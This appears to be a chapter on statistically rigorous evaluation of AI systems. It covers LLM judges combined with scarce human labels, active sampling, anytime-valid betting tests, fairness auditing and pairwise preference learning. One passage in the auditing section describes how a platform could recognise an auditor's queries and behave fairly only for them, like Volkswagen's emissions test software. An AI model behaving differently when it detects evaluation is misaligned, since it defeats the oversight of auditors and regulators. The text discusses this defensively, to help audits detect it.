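Today's language models are much better than those Dorner and colleagues tested, but so are the systems that evaluators want to judge. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models check each other's answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for a total of 56 pairs of judge and system. When they assumed the most favorable mix of human labels, error-rate correction needed fewer labels than direct checking in only six pairs. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, it did not need fewer for any pair.

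The best ratio was 1.45, when GPT-5.5 judged Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but the ratio for that pair was only 0.25. The weighted correction adds at most one to each ratio, so a human label would count as at most 2.45 labels in the best pair, and at most two in the 50 pairs that didn't beat direct checking. This fits the earlier finding that savings above a factor of two require a strong judge and a weak system.

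Choi and colleagues also calculated how much a human label must cost before machine judging saves money, at October 2026 prices. The thresholds for the six successful pairs ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. At $15 per clinician judgment, five of the six would save money.

Judging which answer people prefer is harder than checking exam answers. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes, and none was accurate enough for error-rate correction to beat using the human votes alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. To be good enough, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers has to be right more than 85% of the time when half the answers are good, and more than about 89% of the time when one in five is bad, as at the clinic.

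Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, used a public collection of about 55,000 Arena comparisons. After they removed ties, GPT-5.2 agreed with the human voters 68% of the time. They then estimated how often one model, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo, beat its opponents. GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 72% of that model's comparisons, but people chose the model in 76% of them, so a judge that always picked it would have agreed more often. The correlation between human and machine choices was only 0.18. By the ceiling formula, adding GPT-5.2's choices to 500 human votes would give at most the precision of 517 human votes, and PPI++ improved the estimate only slightly.

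Xu and Sun's own method uses the machine's ratings only where they are likely to help. Suppose a machine judge marks blunt answers as unacceptable. Clinicians might agree for a question about chest pain but prefer bluntness for one about a mild cold. Across all conversations, the two patterns could cancel out and leave almost no correlation between the machine's ratings and the clinicians', even though the machine's ratings are informative for chest pain. Xu and Sun trained a classifier to predict from the text whether GPT-5.2 would agree with the voter, and dropped the machine's choice where agreement looked unlikely. With 100 to 500 human votes, the filtered estimate had a smaller average squared error in every setting than estimates from human votes alone, PPI or PPI++.

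This is consistent with the factor-of-two limit because the filter adds information from the text. It amounts to a new and better judge, whose limit depends on its own accuracy. But the classifier has to learn from human votes, and a clinic with 100 clinician judgments has very few training examples.

The limit also applies only to unbiased methods. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a little bias in return for less variance. They use the human labels to set a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then find the failure rate that best fits all the data within those ranges. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods. A version that treated cases separately according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%,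 with the largest gains when human labels were scarce.

Their analysis also shows how much precision is lost by not knowing the judge's error rates. If the clinic knew both exactly, its 100 human ratings and 1,900 machine-only ratings would be as informative as 100 + 1,900 × ρ², or 733, human judgments, instead of 146. If it instead borrowed the rates from the judge's supplier, and the false-alarm rate were three points too high, the estimate would be about 3.3 points too low, while the reported standard error would be only 1.5 points. More machine ratings would not remove this error. Mistakes in the false-alarm rate matter most when failures are rare, as they usually are with a good system.

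The clinic could also try to improve the judge. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that asking the same model several times and taking a majority vote helps little, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. One small model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors were independent.

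### What breaks the correction

With few human labels, the clinic has only a rough idea of how good its judge is. Its estimate that ρ² is one third comes from 100 conversations, and the true value could plausibly be from about 0.15 to 0.6. The effective sample could therefore be as small as 117 or as large as 233. If the clinic overestimates ρ² when planning, it will collect too few human judgments. For example, if it expected a ρ² of 0.7, it would pay for only 31 clinician judgments to reach a standard error of 4 points, but if the true value were 0.3, the standard error would be 6. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value.

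In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues study how many human labels it takes to measure a judge's agreement with people. The question is pressing when the labels have to come from experts, as with clinical text. Kim reports that Unell and colleagues reduced the measurement error by grouping similar cases and choosing from the groups.

Estimating the weight λ from few labels adds noise. PPI++ is guaranteed to do no worse than human labels alone only when there are many human labels, and in some of Xu and Sun's simulations with a poor predictor it did no better. If the clinicians find no harmful advice in their 100 conversations, their labels are all the same and can't correlate with the machine's marks. The best estimate of λ is then zero, and the clinic has to use the rule of three, which gives an upper bound of 3% on the rate of harmful advice.

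Replacing the judge partway through also breaks the correction. Suppose the supplier updates the judge after it has rated half of the log, and the new version marks 35% of conversations where the old one would have marked 28%. The machine's average over the whole log rises by 3.5 points, although the chatbot's answers haven't changed. If the old version rated all 100 of the clinicians' conversations, the measured difference doesn't include this shift, so the full correction leaves it in the estimate.

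A newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate, either. Yang and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge, using four sizes of one model family and four releases of another. In 18 comparisons between a judge and the next size or release up, accuracy improved significantly only twice, both times between the two smallest models. Even the newest release changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. The clinicians' ratings describe the chatbot's answers, so they stay valid when the judge changes. The clinic can run the new judge on all 2,000 conversations, including the 100 that the clinicians rated, and recompute the correction for another $36.

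Errors in one group of patients are harder to notice. If the judge handles second-language conversations badly, the corrected average for all patients is still unbiased, but the clinic can't apply the same correction to that group alone. Suppose clinicians would reject 40% of the group's 200 conversations and the machine marks only 10%. Subtracting the overall correction of five points would give 5%, an eighth of the true rate. The clinicians' sample includes only about ten of these conversations, so the clinic needs more human ratings from the group to measure a separate correction for it.

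Judges also differ in their biases. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini preferred the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time, while the strongest models they tested showed little sign of this bias. An evaluator therefore has to check each judge on each task.

Noise in the human ratings limits how much any machine can help. Earlier, the clinic assumed that half of the variance in its ratings came from clinicians disagreeing about the same conversation. No judge can predict which clinician will read a conversation, so ρ² can't exceed 0.5, and the clinic can't achieve the values in the last two rows of the table above. Under the same assumption, two clinicians would agree on about 84% of conversations, roughly as often as the machine agrees with a clinician. If one of them read all 2,000 conversations and took the machine's place in the formula, ρ² would be 0.25 and the effective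 sample would be 131, slightly smaller than with the machine.

Chaganty and colleagues had the same problem with paid online workers. If the human judgments had been noise-free, their existing metrics would have made each one worth 1.42 to 1.69 judgments used without the metrics, instead of 1.08 to 1.15. They reduced the noise by asking workers to correct a summary instead of rating it, and counting the edits. Relative to the real differences between summaries, workers disagreed about a third as much as they did when rating overall quality. But each summary cost 40 cents instead of 15, and the number of edits isn't quite the same as quality.

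Random disagreement only makes the estimate less precise, but a mistake that most clinicians share will bias it, because the method treats every difference between human and machine as the machine's error. If clinicians overlook three in ten harmful answers, the corrected harm rate will on average be 30% below the true rate, even if the machine judge caught them all. The clinic can guard against this by having a second clinician reread the conversations that the machine marked and the first clinician passed. The example has only ten such conversations, so this would cost $150.

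## Choosing which cases people judge, and when to stop

The clinic has so far picked conversations at random, so a question about storing pills was as likely to reach a clinician as one about chest pain. It can learn more from 100 judgments by picking conversations with hard-to-predict ratings more often, as long as it knows how likely it was to pick each one. It can also stop reading once the answer is clear, but it then needs a different kind of test.

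### Dividing the log into groups

In stratified sampling, an evaluator divides the cases into groups, draws a random sample from each, and weights each group's average by the group's share of all cases. The clinic's machine judge has already split the log into 560 conversations that it marked as unacceptable and 1,440 that it passed. Clinicians rejected 60% of the marked conversations they read and 6.7% of the others, so the estimate for the whole log is

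0.28 × 60% + 0.72 × 6.7% = 21.6%

This matches the weighted correction, which uses the same information.

For its next 100 judgments, the clinic can decide how many conversations to draw from each group. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that the best number is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its ratings:

readings from a group = total readings × (share × standard deviation) / (sum of share × standard deviation over all groups)

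The standard deviation is 0.49 among the marked conversations and 0.25 among the others. The clinic should therefore read 43 marked conversations and 57 others, instead of the 28 and 72 that match the groups' sizes. This lowers the standard error only from 3.3 points to 3.2, as if the clinic had collected 112 judgments instead of 100. Kim's allocation results showed similarly small gains.

The formula predicts a much larger gain when failures are rare. Suppose the machine flags 5% of conversations as possibly harmful, and 30% of those are harmful, compared with 0.2% of the rest. Reading 35 flagged conversations and 65 others would then be as precise as reading about 390 at random. But there is an 88% chance that none of the 65 unflagged conversations would be harmful. The clinic could then only use the rule of three, which gives an upper bound of about 4.6% for the unflagged group, more than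 20 times the true rate. The predicted precision depends on the 0.2% rate, which the sample is too small to estimate.

### Giving each case its own probability

Groups are coarse, so an evaluator can instead give each case its own probability of being read. The evaluator then weights each rating by the inverse of that probability, as in Horvitz and Thompson's method.

Take a log of four conversations, A to D, of which A and D contain unacceptable advice. The true rate is 50%. The clinic reads A with probability 0.8, B and C with probability 0.5 each, and D with probability 0.2. If it reads A, it counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 unacceptable conversations, and if it reads D, it counts 1/0.2 = 5. B and C always add zero. Dividing by four gives the estimated rate:

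| Unacceptable conversations read | Chance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | 16% | 156% |
| A only | 64% | 31% |
| D only | 4% | 125% |
| Neither | 16% | 0% |

None of these estimates is close to 50%, and two are impossible as rates. Yet their average, weighted by how likely each estimate is, is exactly 50%, so the method is unbiased. With many conversations, the overestimates and underestimates largely cancel.

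They may not cancel if one probability is tiny. If the clinic reads D with probability 0.02, reading it adds 50 unacceptable conversations to the count. The estimate is then 0% or 31% in 98% of samples and at least 1,250% in the rest. It is still unbiased, but nearly every clinic that used it would report far too low a rate and see no sign of the error in its data. If the probability were zero, the estimate would be biased, with an average of 25%.

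Machine predictions reduce the swings if the clinic applies the weights to the difference between human and machine ratings, as the doubly robust estimator does. Suppose the machine gives A a 90% chance of being unacceptable and the others 10% each. The estimate looks stable, staying between 20% and 33%, whenever the clinic doesn't read D. But D is unacceptable, contrary to the machine's prediction, so reading it would push the estimate above 1,100%.

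### Reading where the machine is unsure

Active testing is one way to decide which conversations should have the higher probabilities. An evaluator uses a substitute model to predict which unlabeled cases would be most informative about the tested model's errors, pays for labels on more of those, and reweights the results. *Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to work by Sawade and colleagues in 2010 and Kossen and colleagues in 2021.

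Zrnic and Candès extended the idea in 2024 to averages of any kind of human label, calling it active statistical inference. According to *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2026), the best probability of choosing a case for human judgment is proportional to the typical size of the machine's error on it. Nobody knows that error in advance, so the evaluator uses an uncertainty score instead. For yes-or-no ratings, a common score is twice the smaller of the machine's two probabilities. It is 1 when the machine gives a conversation a 50% chance of being unacceptable, and 0.04 when the machine gives it a 2% chance.

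The danger is a conversation like D, with a low uncertainty score and a large error. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix in uniform sampling:

probability of reading = (1 − τ) × (n/N) × (uncertainty / average uncertainty) + τ × (n/N)

Here n/N is the share of cases the evaluator can read, 5% for the clinic, and τ sets how much of the reading is purely random. If the average uncertainty is 0.25 and τ is 0, the clinic reads the 2% conversation with probability 0.8%, and its rating counts for 125 conversations. With τ at one half, their usual setting, the probability rises to 2.9%, the rating counts for 34 conversations, and no rating can count for more than 40.

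In the version for cases that arrive one at a time, the evaluator must decide immediately whether to have each case judged and can't return to one it skipped. The clinic already has its whole log, so it could do better by choosing the next conversation to read from all those it hasn't read.

### Borrowing from other models' results

Wu and colleagues designed such a method for benchmarks and made large gains by using old test results. They collected the right and wrong answers of about 4,400 AI models on 21,600 questions, in two sets. They treated the older half of the models as history and the newer half as models still to test. A statistical model learns from the history to give each question a list of numbers that roughly describes the skills it needs, and each AI model a matching list that describes its skills. The better the two lists match, the higher the predicted chance of a correct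 answer.

The method's initial estimate of a new model's skills is the average of the old models' skills. After each answer, the method updates this estimate and chooses another question. Early on it favors questions that reveal most about the new model's skills, and later it favors questions with a predicted chance of success near 50%. It always spreads a small part of the selection probability, 5% by default, evenly over all questions. The final estimate is the predicted average plus a weighted correction for the prediction errors, so poor predictions widen the interval but do not bias the estimate.

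With complete histories, the method's effective sample size was four to five times that of random sampling. On one set of 12,000 questions, 1,500 chosen questions gave an interval as narrow as about 7,500 random ones would have. The intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. The advantage shrank with less of the history available, and little of it remained at 0.1%. When Wu and colleagues had no history for a benchmark and borrowed one from another benchmark by matching the wording of questions, the effective sample size was at most 1.32 times that of random sampling. They expect no gain without a history or some other useful source of predictions.

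A newly deployed system usually has no such history. To build one, the clinic would need clinicians to judge many other chatbots in the same conversations, but those conversations would have gone differently with another chatbot because patients respond to what it tells them. Active inference, by contrast, needs only a prediction for each case, which a machine judge can provide. Active testing can use the tested model's own probabilities.

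### Random samples are hard to beat

Methods that need only predictions have a mixed record. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) adapts the benchmark method so that it works on any pool of cases with a predictor and never selects the same case twice. The paper tests the method on eight datasets and compares precision on seven. The method beat plain random sampling on five and lost on two at every budget. One of those two was a Pew survey about online scams, the closest of the eight datasets to the clinic's situation, with 4,273 respondents and a smallest budget of about 107 answers.

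They left out the eighth dataset because its intervals were unreliable. It contained 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent, and the predictor gave 39 of the fraudulent ones less than a 1% chance of fraud. Each of the 39 was like conversation D. With about 3,560 labels, the method's nominal 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate only 64.6% of the time, compared with 92.1% for random sampling. Mixing in uniform sampling did not prevent this, even though it made up half of the method's sampling. A clinic looking for rare harmful advice could get similarly unreliable intervals.

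Retraining the predictor after every label also hurt the method on three datasets, including the Pew survey, where the first update made predictions worse on average. When Wu and colleagues kept the predictor fixed, the method went from doing worse than random sampling with a prediction-based correction to doing better on all three. Keeping it fixed had the opposite effect on three other datasets, where retraining had improved the predictions. With only 100 judgments, the clinic has little data for retraining and would probably do better to keep its judge fixed.

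Sfyraki and Wang reran Zrnic and Candès's experiment on a post-election survey with different values of τ. Purely random reading gave slightly narrower intervals than the usual half-and-half mix. On three more datasets, random reading did about as well as the mix, and often better. They also prove that a particular learning rule for the reading rate converges to the highest constant rate the budget allows. But that rule ignores the content of the current case, so the proof leaves open whether content helps in choosing cases.

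A model's uncertainty may also be a poor guide to its errors. Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimated the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of science and medical questions. When they chose questions by the model's raw uncertainty, the average error of their estimates was nearly twice that of random choice, and 4.5 times as large on one set. A score based on how far the model's probabilities were from an even split gave about 40% less average error than random choice. Both scores use the same probabilities and need no past results, but an evaluator without labeled data to test them on would have had trouble telling which was better.

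Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*. In their analysis, the best probability of choosing a case for human review depends on how much human ratings vary among cases that look alike to the machine judges, and the judges' uncertainty can be a poor measure of that variation. Several judges may disagree about whether slang is unprofessional in a conversation that every clinician would pass, so the clinic learns little by reading it. The same judges may all approve advice about sleeping pills that half the clinicians would reject. In a simulation, choosing cases by the judges' average uncertainty did about as well as choosing at random, and choosing by their disagreement did clearly worse. Estimating the spread of human ratings from the labels collected so far reduced the number of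 labels needed by 10.4%.

To check the judge itself, an evaluator can choose cases as a set. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) draw 20 random sets and compute how closely the judge agrees with other language models on each. People then rate the set on which this agreement is closest to its value over all cases. Compared with using a single random set, this reduced the average error in the judge's measured agreement with people by 18.7%. The estimate may be biased, but they accept this because unbiased estimates from very few labels are often too noisy to use.

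### Stopping at a good moment

An ordinary 95% interval assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of judgments in advance. Suppose a supplier says that 10% of its chatbot's advice is unacceptable, and that the figure is exactly right. A group of clinics judges 1,000 conversations, checks the results after every 100, and raises the alarm the first time the interval excludes 10%. Each check has about a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is about 19%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that if the clinics never stopped checking, they would be certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

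Evaluators often have good reasons to check results early. If the first 20 conversations are terrible, patients should not have to wait until the other 80 are judged for someone to act. Evaluators can limit the risk of error from repeated checks by demanding stronger evidence each time. For example, they can allow a 2.5% chance of error at the first check, 1.25% at the second, and so on, which keeps the total below 5%. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, found that this works but is slow to detect real problems. They recommend a test that evaluators can check after every case.

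### Testing by betting

The evaluator starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets against the hypothesis under test. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavorable, so the evaluator can't expect to get richer. A large fortune is therefore evidence against the hypothesis. For a 5% error rate, the evaluator rejects the hypothesis when the money reaches 1/0.05 = 20 units.

Let the hypothesis be that at most 10% of the chatbot's advice is unacceptable. The clinic stakes all its money on each random conversation, on these terms: an unacceptable one triples the money, and an acceptable one multiplies it by 7/9, or about 0.78. At a true rate of exactly 10%, the bet is fair, since 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1. At any lower rate, the clinic loses on average. A short run might go like this:

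| Conversation | Clinician's mark | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1.00 |
| 1 | Acceptable | 0.78 |
| 2 | Unacceptable | 2.33 |
| 3 | Acceptable | 1.81 |
| 4 | Acceptable | 1.41 |
| 5 | Unacceptable | 4.23 |
| 6 | Unacceptable | 12.70 |
| 7 | Acceptable | 9.88 |
| 8 | Unacceptable | 29.64 |

After eight conversations the clinic has more than 20 units and can reject the supplier's promise. It could have checked its total after every conversation without raising its error rate. To see why, imagine 1,000 clinics playing this game with a chatbot for which the promise is true, each stopping if it reaches 20 units. If more than 50 clinics reached 20, they would together hold more than 1,000 units, more than all 1,000 clinics started with. That can happen by luck in one group, but not on average in a fair game. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, a result known as Ville's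 inequality.

The terms of the bet affect how long the test takes. A bet that triples the money is best if the true rate is 30%, and the clinic would then need about 22 conversations on average. At a true rate of 20%, the same bet would take about 180, while a bet that doubles the money would take about 73. The clinic may change the terms after every conversation, as long as it sets them before seeing the next mark. Chugg and colleagues use a formula that adjusts the stake to the results so far.

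Early stopping saves the most when a system is far from the limit. Suppose the clinic will withdraw the chatbot if more than 5% of its advice is harmful. With well-chosen bets, the clinic would need people to judge about 25 conversations if the true rate is 20%, which would cost $400. If the rate is 10%, it would need nearly 160, which is more than it can afford.

The clinic can reject the promise without knowing the failure rate. Four of the eight conversations were unacceptable, but the clinic stopped just after an unacceptable one, so 50% is probably too high an estimate. Running out of money doesn't show that the chatbot is safe. To show that, the clinic would need a separate bet against the hypothesis that the failure rate is above the limit.

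Zhou and colleagues extend betting to auditors who change which cases they test as they go. They test the hypothesis that the system meets a minimum standard in every group of cases above a certain size. The auditor picks any such group, draws a random case from it, and bets. If the result is disappointing, the auditor can move to another group and keep betting with the same money. If a clinician had chosen the eight conversations above this way, moving from second-language patients to questions about doses, the final 29.64 units would still be valid evidence that some group gets unacceptable advice more than 10% of the time, but they would show nothing about the average. Some of their tests reached a conclusion after only 20 cases. If the search finds no failure, the system has passed only that auditor's attempt. Zhou and colleagues call it robust only if the auditor's strategy would eventually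 find any failing group.

### Auditing a platform from outside

Betting suits outside auditors, who often pay for each query and don't know how many they will need. Consider an auditor who suspects that a lending platform approves men more often than equally qualified women. The auditor submits applications in pairs, one for each sex. In the test by Chugg and colleagues, the money after each pair is multiplied by

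1 + stake × (man's result − woman's result)

where an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. If the platform approves both groups equally often, the average difference is zero and the bet is fair. With the best possible stakes, an auditor would need roughly this many queries:

| Approval rates | Pairs, on average | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 75 | 150 |
| 60% and 50% | 300 | 600 |
| 55% and 50% | 1,200 | 2,400 |

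Halving the gap quadruples the number of queries, and a real auditor needs somewhat more because the best stake depends on the unknown gap.

If the regulator tolerates a small gap, the auditor can subtract it from each pair's difference before betting. Because the difference could favor either sex, the auditor splits the starting money between two bets and needs one of them to grow 40-fold. If the regulator tolerates 5 points and the real gap is 10, the audit takes about 1,500 pairs instead of 300, because the test has to detect the 5 points beyond the tolerance rather than the full 10.

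*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) studies audits that can find either compliance or violation. The audits often ran out of queries before reaching a finding on systems close to the tolerated limit. Comparing approval rates only among applicants who deserved approval took more data than comparing them among all applicants, partly because fewer cases qualify. Seeing the platform's numerical scores instead of its yes-or-no decisions sometimes saved many queries, but helped little near the limit. A gap in scores is also only a proxy for the gap in decisions, which is what the law is likely to address. Unlike the betting test's thresholds, the paper's stopping thresholds don't guarantee an exact error rate.

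Chugg and colleagues tested the betting method on credit, census and insurance data. Repeating an ordinary test after every batch was sometimes faster, but its false-alarm rate was then above 50%. The betting test stayed within its guaranteed error rate and was almost always the fastest method at a given false-alarm rate. It also detected unfairness when an unfair model replaced a fair one after 400 rounds, although later than if the unfairness had been there from the start.

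One of their refinements may be hard to defend in court. An auditor whose budget runs out at 8 units can draw one random number between 0 and 20 and reject the hypothesis if the number is 8 or less. The error rate stays at 5%, but the finding of unfairness then depends on a random draw with a 40% chance of rejection.

All of these guarantees apply only to the answers that the platform gives the auditor. A platform that recognizes an auditor can treat the auditor's applications fairly and everyone else's as before, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. The platform may easily recognize an auditor if hundreds of similar applications arrive from a few new accounts. Auditors and other users can also get different answers without any intent to deceive, as with the GPT models that behaved differently on the ChatGPT website and through the API.

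Suppose the real gap is 10 points, and the platform recognizes 60% of the auditor's pairs and answers those fairly. The auditor then sees an average gap of 4 points and needs about 1,900 pairs instead of 300 to detect it. Sending more applications also makes the auditor easier to recognize. If the platform recognizes every pair, no number of queries will reveal the gap. The auditor's best defense is to ask real applicants to donate the decisions they received and compare those with its own. Donated records have selection problems, but a large mismatch would justify demanding the platform's logs.

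### Choosing cases and stopping early together

In November 2026, Gao and colleagues released a method that chooses cases adaptively and allows valid early stopping. Cases arrive one at a time, and several cheap machine judges rate each one. The method first sends cases to people at random until it has at least 30 human labels. It uses those labels to learn to predict a case's average human rating and how much human ratings vary around that prediction. It then sends each new case to a person with a probability proportional to that variation, and never below a fixed minimum.

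The method builds an interval by betting against every candidate value for the true average. Each bet uses both the weighted human ratings and the machine ratings. The method rules out candidates whose bets have grown to 20 units, and the interval covers the rest. The interval is valid after every case, so the evaluator can stop as soon as it is narrow enough. Inaccurate machine judges make the interval wider but not invalid, because the random selection of cases doesn't depend on the judges being right.

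One test used 10,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons to estimate how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro, acting as a judge, agreed with human voters, which was about 62% of the time. The method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best existing method that also allows early stopping. It needed 483 labels instead of 566 for the political leaning of news articles, and 616 instead of 742 for misinformation in headlines.

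Most of the gain seems to come from how the method combines ratings. In simulations with random selection, it needed 36% fewer labels than a standard prediction-based correction to reach an interval 7 points wide. Adaptive selection then reduced the number of labels needed by the 10.4% mentioned earlier, for an interval 6 points wide. The method assumes that the mix of cases doesn't change over time and that human labels contain no noise, neither of which is true at the clinic.

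Being able to stop at any time requires many more labels. With about 2,000 human labels in the simulation, the method's interval was 5.4 points wide if the evaluator could stop at any time and 3.4 points wide if the evaluator checked the results only once, at the end. Narrowing the first interval to 3.4 points would take about two and a half times as many labels. In the Chatbot Arena test, a simple random sample of about 360 votes, with the number fixed in advance, would have given an interval 10 points wide without any machine judges.

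An evaluator who wants a given precision should therefore work out the sample size beforehand. For a yes-or-no rating, about 385 random judgments are always enough to get within 5 points. Betting is more useful for monitoring whether a system stays within a limit. The clinic could have clinicians read five random conversations a week and keep a bet running against the hypothesis that the chatbot meets its standard. It should adapt the stakes to the results, because the fixed bet described earlier would shrink to about a ten-thousandth of a unit after 50 conversations with a chatbot that fails 5% of the time. If an update then made the chatbot worse, the clinic would first have to win back those losses.

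## Learning what people value from a few comparisons

So far the clinicians have marked each conversation as acceptable or unacceptable. Those labels are enough to estimate a failure rate, but they don't show how people weigh one good thing against another. The city planning its electricity network may want to learn how much extra cost residents would accept to keep more homes in poor districts supplied during a storm. It could ask residents to score every plan out of 100, but evaluators often use pairwise comparisons instead, in which they show a person two outcomes and ask which is preferable.

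### Why people compare instead of scoring

People use rating scales differently. One resident's 70 may be another's 50, and the same resident may become stricter during a session. A strict resident marks both plans down, so the strictness cancels out when residents only have to say which plan is better. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives these calibration problems as a reason to ask for comparisons.

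Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether comparisons are also more accurate. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 online workers, randomly assigning each worker a scoring or comparison version. They then turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two items scored higher.

| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
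|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

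The last two tasks have no right answers, so their "errors" are disagreements between workers. Comparing did better on every task, but its lead was smallest for taglines, which are probably the closest of the seven to a judgment of value. The two methods may also measure slightly different things on subjective tasks. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reports that direct comparisons differed more from converted scores on the more subjective tasks. This difference doesn't show which method is closer to what people value.

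A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 could carry more than six. Shah and colleagues show that, as answers accumulate, error shrinks at the same rate for comparisons and scores, so the choice depends on how noisy each kind of answer is. They suggest trying both on a few items with known answers. An evaluator studying values has no such items, but can ask some questions twice in each form and see which gets more consistent answers.

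Comparisons also don't show whether a person finds any of the options acceptable. A resident who finds all the plans unacceptable can rank them in the same order as a resident who would be happy with any of them. The city can partly address this by including the current network among the outcomes. It then learns which plans the resident considers an improvement, though an improvement on a bad network may still be unacceptable.

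### From answers to utilities

To predict choices between plans that nobody has compared, evaluators assume that each outcome has a latent utility, an unobserved score that lies behind a person's comparisons. People don't always choose the outcome with the higher utility, especially when the two are close. The probit model allows for this. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, use it in this form:

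chance of preferring outcome 1 = Φ((u₁ − u₂) / (√2 × λ))

Here u₁ and u₂ are the utilities, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The formula follows if the person perceives each utility with an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation λ, because the difference between two such errors has standard deviation √2 × λ. If the utilities are equal, the person chooses outcome 1 half the time. The chance is 76% if u₁ exceeds u₂ by λ, and 92% if it exceeds u₂ by 2λ.

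The formula uses only the difference between the utilities, so adding 10 to every utility would leave every prediction unchanged. This is the mathematical reason comparisons can't show whether an outcome is good enough. For a person who never errs, even the sizes of the differences are arbitrary. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024) point out in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* that any rescaling that keeps the outcomes in the same order fits such a person's choices equally well.

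The evaluator still has to estimate the utilities from few answers. Sixteen outcomes make 120 pairs, far too many to ask about. A Gaussian process makes each answer count for similar outcomes too. It treats the utilities of all outcomes as jointly normal before anyone has answered, with a higher correlation between outcomes that are more alike. A common rule is

correlation = exp(−distance² / (2ℓ²))

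where ℓ sets how far apart two outcomes can be and still have similar utilities. The evaluator then updates all the utilities together after each answer.

Suppose plans A and C are alike, with a correlation of 0.8, and plan B is unrelated to both. Each utility starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and λ is 0.5. A resident compares A with B and prefers A. The estimated chance that the resident would also prefer C to B rises from 50% to 76%, even though the resident hasn't judged C. For two plans unlike any of these three, the estimated chance that the resident would prefer one to the other stays at 50%. The evaluator gets an estimate for every plan and a measure of its uncertainty, which is smaller for the plans the resident has judged and for plans like them.

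Benavoli and Azzimonti illustrate the method with an invented person, Alice, who makes 19 comparisons among home temperatures from 10 to 25 °C. Alice likes one temperature for exercise, another for work and a third for relaxing, so her utility has three peaks. A model that gave each extra degree a fixed value could not represent these peaks. Gaussian processes also suit small datasets because they have few settings to estimate. But with only a handful of answers, even ℓ is uncertain, and too large a value makes the estimates look precise for plans quite unlike any the person has seen.

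### Which question to ask next

Suppose a city wants to find the most extra cost a resident would accept for every 100 homes a plan adds to its coverage. The limit is equally likely to be $1 million, $2 million and so on up to $8 million. The city asks the resident to choose between two plans, one of which covers 100 more homes and costs $4.5 million more. If the resident chooses the larger plan, the limit must be at least $5 million, which leaves four possibilities. Two more questions, each halving the remaining possibilities, identify the limit if all three answers are error-free.

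Expected information gain is the average amount by which an answer would reduce the evaluator's uncertainty. Entropy measures that uncertainty in bits:

entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all possibilities)

expected information gain = entropy now − average entropy after the answer

Eight equally likely limits have an entropy of 3 bits and four have an entropy of 2 bits, so the first question gains 1 bit. A question about an extra $1.5 million would have an expected gain of only 0.54 bits, because seven times out of eight the answer would rule out just one limit.

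Now suppose that one answer in five is wrong. After the first question, the four limits that fit the answer have a probability of 20% each, and the other four have 5% each. The entropy has fallen only from 3 bits to 2.72. At this error rate, an answer gains at most 0.28 bits on average, so even with the best questions the city needs about eleven answers on average instead of three. It could also ask each of the three questions five times and use the majority answer. That takes 15 answers and finds the right limit 84% of the time if the errors are independent.

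In practice, the error rate depends on the question. Under the probit model, people err most when two outcomes have nearly equal utility, so answers become more random as the questions approach the resident's limit. The city can stop earlier if all the remaining possible limits would lead it to build the same plan. Lin and colleagues therefore choose questions by how much they are expected to improve the final decision.

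### When choosing the questions helps

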